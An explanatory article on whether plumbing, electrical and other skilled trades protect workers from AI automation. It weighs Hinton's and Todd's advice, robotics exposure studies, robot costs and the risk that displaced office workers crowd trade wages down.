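# Physical trades as a career hedge against AI automation

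## What does the advice to learn a trade claim, and who gives it?

"Learn a trade" is career advice for people who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to take over much of today's office work. A skilled trade, such as plumbing or electrical work, is manual work that people learn over years, usually through an apprenticeship, and that often requires a licence. The trade is meant to be a hedge, a job that keeps its value if other occupations lose theirs. People who give this advice include computer scientists, company heads and career advisers.

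The careful version of the claim is that machines will take over the trades later than office work, so a young plumber can expect more years of good earnings than a young paralegal. The popular version calls the trades "AI-proof", so people who believe it have no reason to ask how long the delay will last or whether it is long enough to repay the cost of training.

In June 2025, the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours published *How not to lose your job to AI*, by cofounder Benjamin Todd. The article gives two reasons to expect a delay in automating physical work: a lack of training data and a lack of robots. Developers train language models on text from the internet, but no comparable store of data exists for physical movement, so robots have to gather it by moving about in the real world, which is slow and expensive. Even if robots worked well tomorrow, factories would have to build about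 a billion of them to do all manual jobs, and they now produce them in the millions.

How much the delay is worth depends on three dates: when AI takes over office work, the year robots become cheap and reliable enough to lower pay in a given trade (the robot date), and when enough displaced office workers move into the trades to reduce pay or openings there (an effect called crowding). Popular lists of safe jobs can obscure all three dates if they rely on AI exposure, a score for how closely an occupation's tasks or abilities match what AI software can do. The score leaves out robots, and a low score does not predict that a job will survive.

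### Geoffrey Hinton on plumbers

The best-known advocate of learning a trade is Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, the technique behind current AI. He spoke about plumbers on Steven Bartlett's podcast *The Diary of a CEO* on 16 June 2025, and The Singju Post published a transcript as *Godfather of AI* (2025).

Hinton was discussing joblessness, which he counted among the risks of AI. He expected AI to replace people in "mundane intellectual labor", often because one person with an AI assistant could do the work of ten. He gave the example of his niece, who answers complaint letters for a health service and now spends five minutes on each instead of 25. Bartlett asked what he would tell people about their careers in a world of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at almost everything. Hinton replied that it would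 be "a long time before it's as good at physical manipulation as us", so plumbing was a good bet. He later called plumbers "less at risk" and predicted that paralegals would not be needed for very long. When Bartlett returned to the question at the end, Hinton said that his own children had enough money from his decade at Google, but that children without such money should train as plumbers.

Hinton also put limits on the advice. He guessed in 2025 that superintelligence would arrive in 10 to 20 years, between 2035 and 2045, though he allowed that it might take 50. He said that such systems would "get to be better than us at everything". An apprentice who started that summer and trained for four or five years would have roughly 5 to 15 years of qualified work before then. Robots capable of plumbing might come later or sooner than superintelligence. Either way, he was promising only a delay.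 He also did not think that being manual makes a job safe, and gave ditch digging as his example of a job lost to machines.

It is uncertain who said "until the humanoid robots show up", the words that directly follow the remark about plumbers. The Singju Post's transcript attributes them to Bartlett, but a few lines later it wrongly attributes to Hinton an answer about following one's heart and building companies, which Elon Musk gave in a clip Bartlett had just introduced. Whoever said it, the qualification matches what Hinton said elsewhere in the interview.

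News coverage can easily turn a remark about timing into a promise of safety. Burleigh (2025) reported the same interview for the business magazine Fortune a day later, in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says this sector will be safe*. The sector was healthcare. Hinton was talking about demand for care, and did not say that machines would fail to learn medicine. If doctors became five times as efficient, he said, patients would take five times as much care, so doctors would not necessarily lose work.

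### Advocates with a stake

Unlike Hinton, some advocates have an interest in a larger supply of tradespeople. Jim Farley, the chief executive of Ford, has argued that AI will eliminate a large share of American office jobs while the country runs short of skilled manual workers; Ford's factories and dealers employ electricians and mechanics. Mike Rowe, who presented the television series *Dirty Jobs*, runs a foundation that awards scholarships for trade training, and he was campaigning for the trades long before chatbots became popular. According to a March 2026 headline in Fortune, the chief executive of Palantir named trade workers as one of only two kinds of people who would succeed in the AI era. Palantir sells AI software, so it gains when customers believe that such software will transform office work.

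The advice may still be right, and an employer who cannot fill vacancies knows about a shortage first-hand. But employers and recruits have different interests in how many people join the trade. More electricians would fill the employer's vacancies but would also tend to hold down the pay that attracted the recruit.

### Todd's four tests

Todd's article of 2025 asks a broader question than whether robots can do a job. He wants to know which skills will gain value as AI improves. When machines take over one task, he argues, the skill of doing it loses value, while the remaining tasks often gain, because they become a bottleneck: work that still needs people after machines have taken over the tasks around it, and that therefore limits output. He looks for skills that pass at least two of four tests, and ideally all of them:

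- The skill is hard for AI.
- Organisations need it to deploy AI.
- It produces something people want much more of as it gets cheaper or better.
- It is hard for other people to learn.

The tests separate kinds of physical work that the popular advice lumps together.

| Job | Hard for AI? | Needed to deploy AI? | Much more wanted? | Hard for others to learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre electrician | Yes | Yes | Yes, while the building boom lasts | Yes |
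| Household plumber | Yes | No | Partly | Disputed |
| Delivery driver | Less and less | No | Yes | No |

Todd's own example of a physical skill worth learning is data-centre electrical work. The work is precise and mistakes are costly. AI companies need data centres to expand, and new electricians take years to qualify, so supply responds slowly when demand jumps. 80,000 Hours' *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?*, a chapter of Todd's 2026 book, reports that electricians in Virginia, where companies are building many data centres, earn 37% more than the national average. But this figure compares places at a single point in time, so the gap could reflect living costs or the mix of jobs, and it does not show how much of the difference comes from data centres.

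Todd rates household plumbing below the work of data-centre electricians. His chapter places plumbing with surgery among the tasks that machines are significantly further from mastering than driving, but says without explanation that it does not look attractive on the other three tests. Todd is plainly right that AI deployment doesn't depend on household plumbers, since a company can run a chatbot without anyone fixing a kitchen tap. His judgement on demand is less clear, because a household with one leak wants one repair, however cheap repairs become, but Todd himself lists nicer housing among the things people might buy far more of, and that involves new bathrooms. His judgement on learning is the hardest to follow. Plumbers, like electricians, usually serve an apprenticeship of several years, and Todd counts slow entry in the electrician's favour. Data-centre work seems to distinguish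 his electrician from the plumber more than the length of the training does.

The protection that physical work gives delivery drivers is already weakening. In 2025 Todd listed driving among the skills with an uncertain future and wrote that mass layoffs of drivers within five years would not surprise him. By the time of the book, he thought driving was close to solved, with the robotaxi company Waymo growing by more than 10% a month. Delivery jobs also involve carrying parcels up stairs, which is a separate problem. Demand would probably grow as deliveries got cheaper, as it did for taxi rides, but this helps drivers only while people still drive the vans. The job is also easy to enter, and Todd's chapter reports that ride-sharing apps cut drivers' wages by about 20% while the number of drivers tripled.

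Complex physical skills were only one of six groups of skills that 80,000 Hours recommended in 2025. The others were using AI to solve real problems, personal effectiveness, leadership, communications and taste, and getting things done in government. Todd wrote that his single piece of practical advice would be to learn to deploy AI on real problems, which many people can start doing in their current job. Under physical skills he mentioned electricians and builders in data centres, semiconductor technicians and people who oversee surgery, but not household plumbers.

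### What changed in 2026

In his book, Todd says the reader should "probably not" retrain as a plumber. Pay in manual jobs may grow faster than in many office jobs, but it starts from a lower base, and some office skills will also be hard to automate. Complex physical skills are no longer one of the main groups he recommends, though building data centres and maintaining robots appear in a secondary list of specialisms. He expects jobs that depend on physical presence or complex manipulation to keep pace with the rest of the economy but not obviously outpace it. He had already made much the same forecast for construction workers in 2025, so the change is mostly in emphasis.

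In an 80,000 Hours interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded on 7 May 2026, Todd considered a college student who could become a consultant. Consulting still pays much more than plumbing, he said, and even if consultants' pay falls and plumbers' pay rises, plumbers' pay might not overtake consultants' for quite a long time. He said such a student should first look for office work that is hard for AI, such as work heavy in social skills, management or messy problems. But for people already undecided between college and a trade, he said the argument for complex physical skills is stronger than it used to be.

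Todd disagrees with Hinton less than the headline in Qureshi's summary, "Why college students shouldn't retrain as plumbers", suggests. Both men expect physical work to hold out longer, and both expect robots to catch up eventually. Hinton compared plumbers with paralegals and call-centre workers, whose jobs he thought would go soon, while Todd compared them with consultants, who earn more and may be able to move into a safer part of their own field. Todd's conclusion depends on when the two lines would cross, but he gave no estimate of this.

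### Why short timelines sharpen the advice

That date depends on how fast AI progresses. "Short timelines" is the view that AI able to do most cognitive work will arrive within a few years. On this view, an office career has less time to pay off, and AI may replace office careers, but not yet trades, before today's students have settled into a profession.

Much of the evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. It gives models tasks that skilled people have also done and reports a "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months, or growing eightfold each year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the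 measurements for METR in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and found some capabilities still improving exponentially. Todd (2025) had attributed the scarcity of automation partly to AI managing only one-hour tasks in software engineering, its strongest field. If the horizon has kept doubling every four months since then, one hour has become about 19, and that explanation is already out of date.

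In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, the most bullish member of the group had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. The update followed METR's estimate that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly thanks to AI.

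There are good reasons to doubt that office work as a whole will follow the same curve. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's measure with data from inside AI companies. He calculated that the extrapolated horizons at an 80% success rate were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap would mean a lag of about 20 months if the real-world horizon also doubled every four months, but Naam found that the gap is growing, so the lag could be considerably longer.

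AI models are also weak at judgement. Newsroom America describes a test in which models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results support Todd's advice to look for messy office work before giving up on office jobs, at least for those who can get such work.

Short AI timelines do not necessarily prolong a plumber's advantage over office workers. If automated researchers speed up AI research, they may speed up robotics too, so robots could be able to do a plumber's work sooner as well. METR tests AI on computer tasks, so its figures help estimate when AI could automate routine office work but are of little use to a prospective apprentice trying to predict when robots could do the same to a trade.

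## How much of a plumber's or electrician's work can machines do now?

Replacing a leaking valve under the bathroom floor of an old house takes a plumber at least six steps, and machines can help with only some of them.

| Step | What the plumber does | What machines can do today |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Finds the source of the water and the part that failed | AI software can suggest causes from a description or photograph |
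| Access | Shuts off the water, clears the room, lifts floorboards | Neither software nor robots can do this |
| Cutting | Removes a seized valve without damaging the old pipe | Neither |
| Joining | Fits the new valve to the old pipe | Neither |
| Testing | Turns the water back on and checks for drips | Neither, though software can interpret pressure readings |
| Sign-off | Confirms that the repair is safe and answers for it | AI software can draft the report and invoice, but a person takes responsibility |

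"Neither" in the table means that no robot can reliably do the step in an unfamiliar house, although robots cut and weld metal in factories, where each piece arrives in a known position. That is an inference from robots' limits at easier tasks, such as turning a key, which developers have shown robots doing only slowly and with particular locks.

Nordqvist (2026) similarly argues in *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* that software can answer the customer's inquiry, prepare a quote and book the visit, but a trained person still has to perform and check the repair. The repair is then the bottleneck, and a plumber who spends less time on paperwork may simply fit in more visits. In electrical work, software can calculate cable sizes, but someone has to pull the cable through the wall.

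### What exposure scores measure

Most AI exposure scores cover only the work that software could do, and the trades look very safe on them. According to Nordqvist, the Budget Lab at Yale University compared seven such scores and found strong agreement that plumbers had minimal exposure. Of the 17.3 million Americans who design, build and maintain the built environment, the Brookings Institution found that 83.6%, including 772,000 electricians, work in occupations with below-average AI exposure.

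The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published its own classification, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, on 27 August 2026. It combines five outside measures. Three are theoretical estimates of what AI could do in each occupation, and two draw on records of how people use the chatbots Claude and Copilot. BLS ranked occupations on each measure, took each occupation's median rank on the theoretical measures and its median rank on the usage measures, and used an algorithm to sort 831 occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure groups.

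BLS notes that the theoretical measures assume AI no more capable than it was in mid-2023, and that most of the five cover only language models. The theoretical measures also treat each job as a bundle of separate tasks, so they miss bottlenecks, where the rest of the job depends on a task AI can't do. This may make plumbers look more replaceable than they are, since an automated quote is of little use without the repair.

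In *How exposed is work to robotics?*, Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) used a language model to condense 78 documents on robotics into 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping, moving over terrain and sensing touch. Another model then rated how closely each capability relates to each of 52 human abilities listed in O\*NET, a US database of occupations. The researchers averaged 20 ratings for each of the 832 pairs and scaled the result to a score from 0 to 1.

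Adding up an ability's 16 values gives its total relatedness to robotics, R. Manual dexterity has an R of 7.00, and written expression has 0.31. The exposure of an occupation is the average R of its abilities, weighted by how important each ability is in the job (I) and how much of it the job demands (L):

raw exposure = sum of (R × I × L) ÷ sum of (I × L)

Suppose a job used only those two abilities, with a weight (I × L) of 0.4 for manual dexterity and 0.2 for written expression. Its raw exposure would be (7.00 × 0.4 + 0.31 × 0.2) ÷ 0.6, or about 4.8. With the weights swapped, it would be about 2.5. Sartor and his coauthors calculated raw exposure for 774 occupations, then rescaled the scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

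On this scale, construction and extraction (mainly building and mining) has the highest robotics exposure of 22 job families, at +1.12, and the lowest exposure to AI software, at −1.33. Across all 22 families, the two rankings have a correlation of −0.93, where −1 would mean that one is the exact reverse of the other. The jobs least exposed to AI software therefore tend to be the ones robots would affect most if they worked well.

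The average for the construction family may exaggerate the exposure of plumbers and electricians, who are not among the 20 most exposed occupations that Sartor and colleagues list. Pile-driver operators rank first, and the list also includes crane, paving and excavator operators. These operators control heavy machines, often on open ground, and their high exposure helps raise the construction average.

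The index measures how much work each capability is relevant to, whether or not robots are close to having it. The researchers call it an upper bound because they told the model to assume that robots already had each capability, and to ignore cost, reliability and regulation. The index also treats capabilities as separate, although fitting a valve takes sight, grip and force control at the same time. Removing touch and force sensing changes the ranking less than removing any other capability, yet a plumber working behind a pipe may rely on little else.

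### What robots have shown, and what they cost

For Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), Russell Legate-Yang and Maxim Massenkoff instead judged whether robots demonstrated so far could perform each physical task in O\*NET. They found that robots could do about three-quarters of physical tasks, which make up 34% of all American working hours, but mostly in limited settings. According to a Korean news report on the study, *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), the researchers distinguished between places designed for robots (such as assembly lines), orderly places (such as warehouses), and unpredictable places (such as roads).

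General repair, the closest job to plumbing among those Anthropic singles out, was an exception to the overall pattern because robots could do little of it even in highly controlled environments. Installation and repair nevertheless scores +0.92 in Sartor and colleagues' index, close to construction. The two results are compatible because robots would matter a great deal to repair work if they had the skills, but they mostly lack them at present.

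Cost is another obstacle. Anthropic found that robots were cheaper than people for only 0.3% of job tasks. 최 reports that a robot with cameras and AI can weld, but that automating the work around the weld, such as moving large parts, climbing ladders and inspecting the result, would cost about five times as much as a person.

If robot prices keep falling at their past rate of about 3% a year, robots will take 40 years to become competitive for 10% of tasks. This estimate depends too heavily on the assumed rate for an apprentice to rely on it as a forecast. Forty years of 3% cuts would make robots about 70% cheaper, but if prices fell by 15% a year, the same reduction would take less than eight years.

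### Why physical work lags

Todd gave the shortage of movement data as a reason for delay. Because of this shortage, a robot that learns a task in one place cannot handle a different object or room. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, call this failure to transfer skills the main bottleneck. They reviewed robots for the research group Epoch AI in February 2026 and rated 14 tasks on a scale from early research to commercial use.

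Rivière and Denain's closest match to an electrician's work is connecting cables inside a PC case, where space is tight and the robot can see little. They rated this task as having "significant limits in lab", and no robot had attempted the whole job. In one experiment, a robot inserted four types of rigid connector without a failure, but took 27 seconds for each. The Chinese battery maker CATL claimed 99% reliability and human speed for robots doing a harder task, plugging flexible cables into battery packs. But those robots work on a production line, where they handle the same type of pack repeatedly.

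Assembling unfamiliar flat-pack furniture, which involves tools, varied parts and a long plan, got the lowest rating. In the best demonstration, a robot positioned one type of plank while a person drove all the screws. Physical Intelligence, which develops AI for robots, attempted demanding tasks such as turning a key in a lock and succeeded about 52% of the time on average. Warehouse robots, by comparison, pick up items successfully over 99% of the time.

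A repair also involves many steps in a row, so small failure rates add up. Nordqvist cites two simulation results from Stanford University's AI Index. The leading system succeeded at 89.4% of short handling tasks, while the leading team in a contest of longer household activities completed 12.4% of them. If a robot succeeded at each of the plumber's six steps 95% of the time and could not recover from mistakes, it would finish 74% of its jobs. To finish 99%, it would need to succeed at each step about 99.8% of the time.

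Robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. Rivière and Denain do not consider this the main obstacle, since a robot can work 20 hours a day and speed matters little for a task like folding laundry in an empty house. Speed would matter more to a plumbing customer, whose two-hour valve replacement would take 6 to 20 hours, probably with the water off.

Some of these ratings may already be out of date, most likely those for laundry and parcel sorting, where robots were close to commercial use in February. The repair ratings seem less likely to be outdated, because Anthropic found in September that robots could still do little repair work.

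### The case for fast progress

Once a robot's AI model has had broad general training, developers can train it for a new task with little extra data. Physical Intelligence added less than nine hours of task-specific data for most of its demanding tasks. It trained another model on data from about 104 homes, and a robot using that model could tidy bedrooms in homes it had never seen. Language models improved quickly once developers stopped building a separate model for each task and trained general models on vast amounts of text. Robot developers hope the same approach will work for them. The Toyota Research Institute tested it in 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials, and a broadly trained model matched or beat single-task models on nearly every task.

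If general-purpose robots work well, progress could accelerate, because companies will sell more of them and each one can gather more data. A company can also copy a skill from one robot to a million others overnight, whereas every apprentice has to learn it from the beginning. Past trends would then be a poor guide. By Anthropic's estimate, about 2% of the physical work still beyond robots has come within their reach annually. At that pace, halving the remainder would take about 34 years. But that trend mostly reflects machines that engineers programmed for one repetitive job. Sartor and colleagues point out that the time and expense of installing and programming a robot are a large barrier to its use, and general-purpose robots could reduce both.

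AI that writes software can also help with robots directly. In August 2025 Anthropic asked employees with no robotics expertise to make a robot dog perform various tasks (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, *Project Fetch*, 2026). The team that could use Claude got more done and worked faster than the team without it. By June 2026 Claude could set up and run the robot by itself, though it still struggled to move a ball precisely. People already steer some robots remotely, and an AI that could do any remote job might be able to do that too.

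These are good reasons not to count on decades of protection, but they are weaker for plumbing than for housework, because a bad pipe joint can flood a house while a badly folded shirt does no harm. Robots will also collect most of their data where they are already useful, in warehouses and laundries, and little of it under the floors of old houses.

### Repairing old houses and building new ones

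A machine that can't do a plumber's whole job can still take over some of the work. This is easiest in new construction, where the designer can change the building to suit the machine. Two robots now on sale do construction tasks without needing hands or legs. Dusty Robotics, an American company, sells a small wheeled robot that prints the floor plan onto bare concrete, so workers spend less time measuring and chalking lines. The toolmaker Hilti sells one that drills the ceiling holes installers use to hang pipes and cable trays.

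Prefabrication, making parts of a building in a factory, goes further. A manufacturer can fit out a whole bathroom with pipes, wiring and tiles, and a crane lifts it into place. Site plumbers only connect it to the rest of the building. People may still do most of the factory work at first, but each can learn a few repeated operations instead of a whole trade. Engineers can also arrange a factory around robots, and Rivière and Denain found that robots do well in such places.

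Builders have long hoped to move construction work into factories, but the results have often been disappointing. Katerra, an American start-up that raised about $2 billion to industrialise construction, went bankrupt in 2021. Large modules are expensive to transport, and sites and local rules vary. Cheaper robots would lower factory costs but not transport costs.

The distinction complicates Todd's preference for data-centre electricians over household plumbers. Data centres are large, new and repetitive, so they suit prefabrication unusually well. Demand is stronger for data-centre electricians today, but plumbers who repair old houses may be better protected from machines because the pipes vary from house to house.

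### How long would it take to build enough robots?

Todd's other reason for delay was that doing all manual jobs would take about a billion robots. If factories make one million capable robots in the first year and double their output every year, they make 512 million in the tenth year, which brings the total to 1,023 million. If output triples every year instead, the total reaches 1,093 million in the seventh year. Even if each robot lasted only five years, 992 million of the 1,023 million would still be working in the tenth year, since most would be nearly new.

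The growth rate is much more doubtful. An output of 512 million robots a year would be more than five times the number of vehicles the world's carmakers now produce, and would require motors, gears and batteries on the same scale. Demand would also have to keep up, and it will not if the robots are poor at most jobs.

Robots could enter the trades well before there are a billion of them. The BLS projections that Nordqvist reports imply that the United States has roughly half a million plumbers and pipefitters and somewhat over 800,000 electricians. A robot working 20 hours a day at a quarter of human speed would do five hours of human work, so replacing all these people would take about two million robots. Under annual doubling, factories would have made three million by the end of the second year. Tradespeople are also expensive to employ, so buyers would have a reason to use capable robots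 for this work early.

But the count starts only when a robot can do the job, and the first mass-produced robots may not be able to. Manufacturers will probably sell first to warehouses and factories, where the tasks are easier and one customer can order thousands. A robot that moves boxes well may be unable to repair a pipe under a bathroom floor. Licensing rules and insurers could delay robots further by requiring a qualified person to check every joint or circuit. That would protect experienced plumbers more than beginners. If one plumber could supervise several robots, contractors would need fewer apprentices long before they could do without plumbers.

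## What happens to trade wages if many office workers lose their jobs?

Plumbers and electricians could lose pay long before robots can do their work if enough displaced office workers enter these trades. Their pay could also rise if automation makes the economy richer and customers spend more on buildings and repairs. The effect on wages depends mostly on whether demand for trade work grows faster than the number of people who can do it.

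### Why automating office work could raise trade pay

If AI makes office work cheap and trade work becomes the bottleneck, employers will compete for tradespeople. Todd's 2025 80,000 Hours article cites an Epoch AI estimate that people could do about a third of all work tasks remotely. If AI took over all of these tasks, the economy would produce two to ten times as much, and pay for the remaining tasks would probably rise by about the same factor.

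*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) reaches a similar result with a model of three groups: workers AI can replace, workers who help build AI, and workers who do neither. Plumbers would fit best in the last group, which receives a fixed share of national income in the model, so its pay rises in line with the economy. But the model also fixes the number of people in each group, so it assumes that office workers who lose their jobs can't crowd into plumbing.

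Partial automation can even help workers whose own jobs it changes. Todd gives the example of bank tellers. After cash machines spread in the 1990s, tellers per branch fell from 21 to 13, but branches became so much cheaper to run that banks opened many more. Total teller employment rose for two decades, and tellers spent more of their time talking to customers. Employment peaked in 2008 and has since declined, probably because online banking lets customers avoid the branch. Plumbers might go through the same two stages if software first made their visits cheaper and robots later made the visits unnecessary.

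Hinton rejected the comparison with cash machines in his 2025 interview. He thought AI was more like the machines that replaced ditch diggers, because it would take over routine intellectual work as a whole and leave few new tasks of that kind for people. If he is right, more office workers will have to look for physical work, which makes crowding in the trades more likely.

According to Todd, wages in GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of automation, first rise about tenfold under the default assumptions, as the remaining human tasks become major bottlenecks. They collapse in the late 2030s, when AI takes over the last of those tasks. If people remain necessary for just 1% of tasks, wages instead rise indefinitely, with everyone doing that 1%.

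The tenfold rise is not a forecast for plumbers. People in the model can all move into the last human tasks and still earn more because output grows so much. A real plumber would share in that growth only if customers spent enough of their extra income on plumbing, and office workers would need years of training before they could compete for the work.

Some customers would also become poorer. In Jackson and Kanik's model, the pay of workers whom AI can replace falls even as the economy grows. A homeowner who has lost an office job will still pay to stop a leak but may put off a new bathroom. Tradespeople who work for companies or wealthy households would be at less risk than those who renovate ordinary homes.

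### How much could crowding lower pay?

A simple formula combines demand and crowding:

w = (D/L)^(1/e)

w is the wage, D is the level of demand and L is the number of workers, all set to 1 at the start. The elasticity of demand, e, is the percentage increase in the amount of work customers buy when its price falls by 1%. The formula rearranges the demand curve L = D × w^(−e).

Sartor and colleagues' table of job families lists 17.4 million Americans in office and administrative support and 9.0 million in business and financial occupations. If 5% of these 26.4 million people moved into construction and extraction, they would add 1.3 million workers to a workforce of 6.3 million, an increase of 21% (rounded to 20% in the following table).

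| Elasticity of demand | Change in pay if demand stays the same | Change in pay if demand grows 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −31% | +17% |
| 1 | −17% | +8% |
| 2 | −9% | +4% |

If the workforce grows by 20% and the elasticity is 1, pay falls to 1 ÷ 1.2 = 0.83 of its old level when demand stays the same, and rises to 1.3 ÷ 1.2 = 1.08 times that level when demand grows by 30%. With an elasticity of 0.5, both results are squared, so the loss and the gain are larger. Pay rises whenever demand grows faster than the workforce, whatever the elasticity.

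The 5% is only an illustration, and the effect on pay depends heavily on which trades these people enter. If they also spread across installation and repair jobs, which employ another 6.1 million, the combined workforce grows by 11% and pay falls by about 10% at an elasticity of 1. But if all 1.3 million followed the popular advice and became plumbers or electricians, they would roughly double the number of people in those two trades, and pay would halve at the same elasticity.

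The formula also treats all workers as interchangeable. Someone who has just left an accounts department can carry pipe but can't replace a licensed plumber, so an influx of office workers would first lower the pay of helpers and apprentices. Experienced plumbers might gain from cheaper assistants.

The right elasticity probably varies within a trade. It is low for emergency repairs, so their price could fall steeply, and higher for renovation.

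Finally, D and L are linked. The layoffs that send people into the trades also reduce what those people can spend, while the profits from AI may pay for new buildings elsewhere. Pay may also adjust slowly. If union agreements keep wages up, crowding will lead to a shortage of jobs for newcomers.

### How easily do office workers move into manual jobs?

*The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (Fan, 2025) gives reasons to expect displaced office workers to move into the trades slowly. Fan used O\*NET to measure how much cognitive, manual and interpersonal skill each occupation requires, and had a language model judge which of 19,200 tasks AI could do. Workers move most easily between jobs that need similar skills, so a displaced bookkeeper would look first at other office jobs. But AI affects many of those jobs at the same time, which leaves workers with few good alternatives, and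 they recover only about 20% of their wage losses by changing occupation.

Fan's estimates of how workers respond to pay suggest that crowding might be slow at first. For moves between different kinds of skill, a 10% rise in an occupation's relative pay initially attracts less than 1% more workers (a short-run elasticity of 0.07), but eventually attracts roughly 11% more (a long-run elasticity of about 1.1).

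Adjustment is harder when automation happens quickly. Changes in employment absorbed about two-thirds of the shifts in demand from gradual automation in the past. In a scenario where AI reaches a similar scale by 2030, changes in employment absorb less than a third at first, and pay in the affected jobs falls more sharply.

This hurts office workers but gives tradespeople some protection. That protection may be weaker than the estimates suggest, because Fan derived them from earlier automation, which mainly affected routine manual jobs. A bookkeeper who can't find office work at an acceptable wage may accept a change of occupation that few people made before. School leavers don't have to change occupation, so if many of them choose an apprenticeship over university, the trades could become crowded even without office workers retraining.

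Educated workers have moved into lower-level jobs before. In *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks* (2016), the economists Paul Beaudry, David Green and Benjamin Sand argued that American demand for cognitive work weakened after about 2000, while the supply of graduates kept growing. Graduates took jobs that less educated people used to do, pushing some of those people into still lower-paid work or out of the labour force. Something similar could affect the trades indirectly if former office workers took jobs in shops and warehouses and the people they displaced applied for apprenticeships. But graduates after 2000 could mostly take lower-level jobs without several years of new training, so their experience is weak evidence of how many people would enter a licensed trade.

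*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models how the best tax policy changes once office workers start to consider manual jobs. Until then, it is best to subsidise AI and tax traditional capital such as machinery and buildings. Afterwards, it is best to tax AI and subsidise traditional capital and manual work. The model does not predict how many people will move, because its workers cannot switch from cognitive to manual work. But a subsidy for manual work would encourage more of it, which might increase competition for tradespeople already in the field.

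### How licences and apprenticeships slow entry

Where the law requires a licence, people who want to become electricians or plumbers first need supervised experience, so an employer or a training centre has to accept them. ClickOnDetroit's *Trade Up* (2025) describes a five-year apprenticeship that a Detroit training centre runs with a local branch of the electrical workers' union. Apprentices started at $22 an hour and could expect more than $50 by graduation. Applications were open for just five days that June.

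A trade can be short of qualified workers and still turn beginners away, because contractors need people who can work alone, and each apprentice takes up some of those workers' time. One electrical apprentice in Ohio waited two years for a place, according to Business Journal Daily's *Apprentice Lights Path for Women in the Electrical Trade*, though her wait may not be typical.

*Skilled trades leaders admit 'nothing is future-proof'* (Fore, 2026) reports that less than half of apprentices finish their training. A training centre that wants 100 more qualified electricians therefore has to admit over 200 apprentices and wait several years. If many office workers applied, waiting lists would grow first. Many applicants would never get in, and qualified electricians would keep their pay for a while. Roofing, drywall and labouring jobs are generally easier to enter, so an influx of workers could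 lower pay there much sooner.

These limits can loosen. Fore cites a survey in which only 28% of school counsellors often recommended apprenticeships, so many more young people might apply if counsellors changed their advice. Employers facing a long shortage also have a reason to expand training. Knox Pages, a local news site in Ohio, describes a programme in which school pupils complete 49 online modules and 54 virtual-reality exercises, such as wiring outlets, then go directly into an orientation programme with the electrical workers' union. The online and virtual-reality training prepares beginners before they need much of an electrician's time, but it does not replace the apprenticeship.

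Simpler products can reduce the need for qualified workers. *In the age of AI* (Alter, 2026) describes low-voltage lighting that people can plug in with computer cables, and plastic pipes with snap fittings that take less time and skill to join. Alter still considers plumbing the trade most resistant to AI. Like prefabrication, such products would affect new construction first.

### How long will the data-centre boom last?

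Data centres are the clearest case of AI raising demand for trades today. Knox Pages quotes an estimate that Ohio has 25 to 30 years' worth of electrical work, much of it in data centres. Such estimates assume that companies will build what they now plan. Demand for electricians to wire new data centres also depends on the pace of building. If a state goes from adding ten data centres a year to adding five, it needs only half as many people to build them, even though the number of data centres is still growing.

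Even if AI companies want to keep building data centres, voters may stop them. *Construction's Data Center Gamble* (Erlich, 2026) cites surveys in which 75% of Americans opposed data-centre construction in August 2026, after opinion had moved by 61 points in a year. Alter reports that several states voted on moratoriums in the November elections, and that the winner of the Texas governor's race had promised to impose them. Companies could move projects to states that allow them, but an electrician with a house, a family and a state licence would find it harder to move.

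A campaign promise is not yet a ban, and electricians have plenty of other work, so Alter's suggestion that the electoral backlash may have "crushed" demand for them is premature. But the backlash weakens the case for choosing the trade because of data centres alone. When the data-centre boom ends, whether because of politics or because companies have built enough, its electricians will look for work in houses, offices and factories. They would add to the competition there, and unlike office workers who are retraining, they would already be qualified.

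### Is crowding visible yet?

Recent accounts of the job market seem to contradict each other. Entrepreneur's *Blue-Collar Careers Were Supposed to Be AI-Proof*, which summarises a New York Times report from spring 2026, describes a 40% fall since 2022 and hiring in manufacturing and construction at 2009 recession levels. But Annie Lowrey wrote in The Atlantic in October, in a passage that Alter quotes, that demand for pipe fitters and crane operators in their twenties had "soared". She added that early-career manual workers in many regions were earning six figures.

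The two accounts conflict largely because they measure different things. Entrepreneur's headline applies the 40% to hiring, while its text applies it to job openings, which employers can advertise without filling. The figure also includes factory workers, so it does not measure how plumbers or electricians alone fared. Starting the comparison in 2022 makes the fall look larger, because American employers advertised a record number of jobs that year after the pandemic. Lowrey chose two specialised occupations that benefit from large construction projects. Both accounts could be accurate if a few trades were strong while the market for manual work as a whole was weak.

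Employment figures support that reading. The newsletter Apricitas Economics reported in 2025 that the United States had lost 65,000 industrial jobs over a year, after gaining 250,000 in 2024. Construction slowed, but manufacturing and transportation accounted for the vast majority of the losses.

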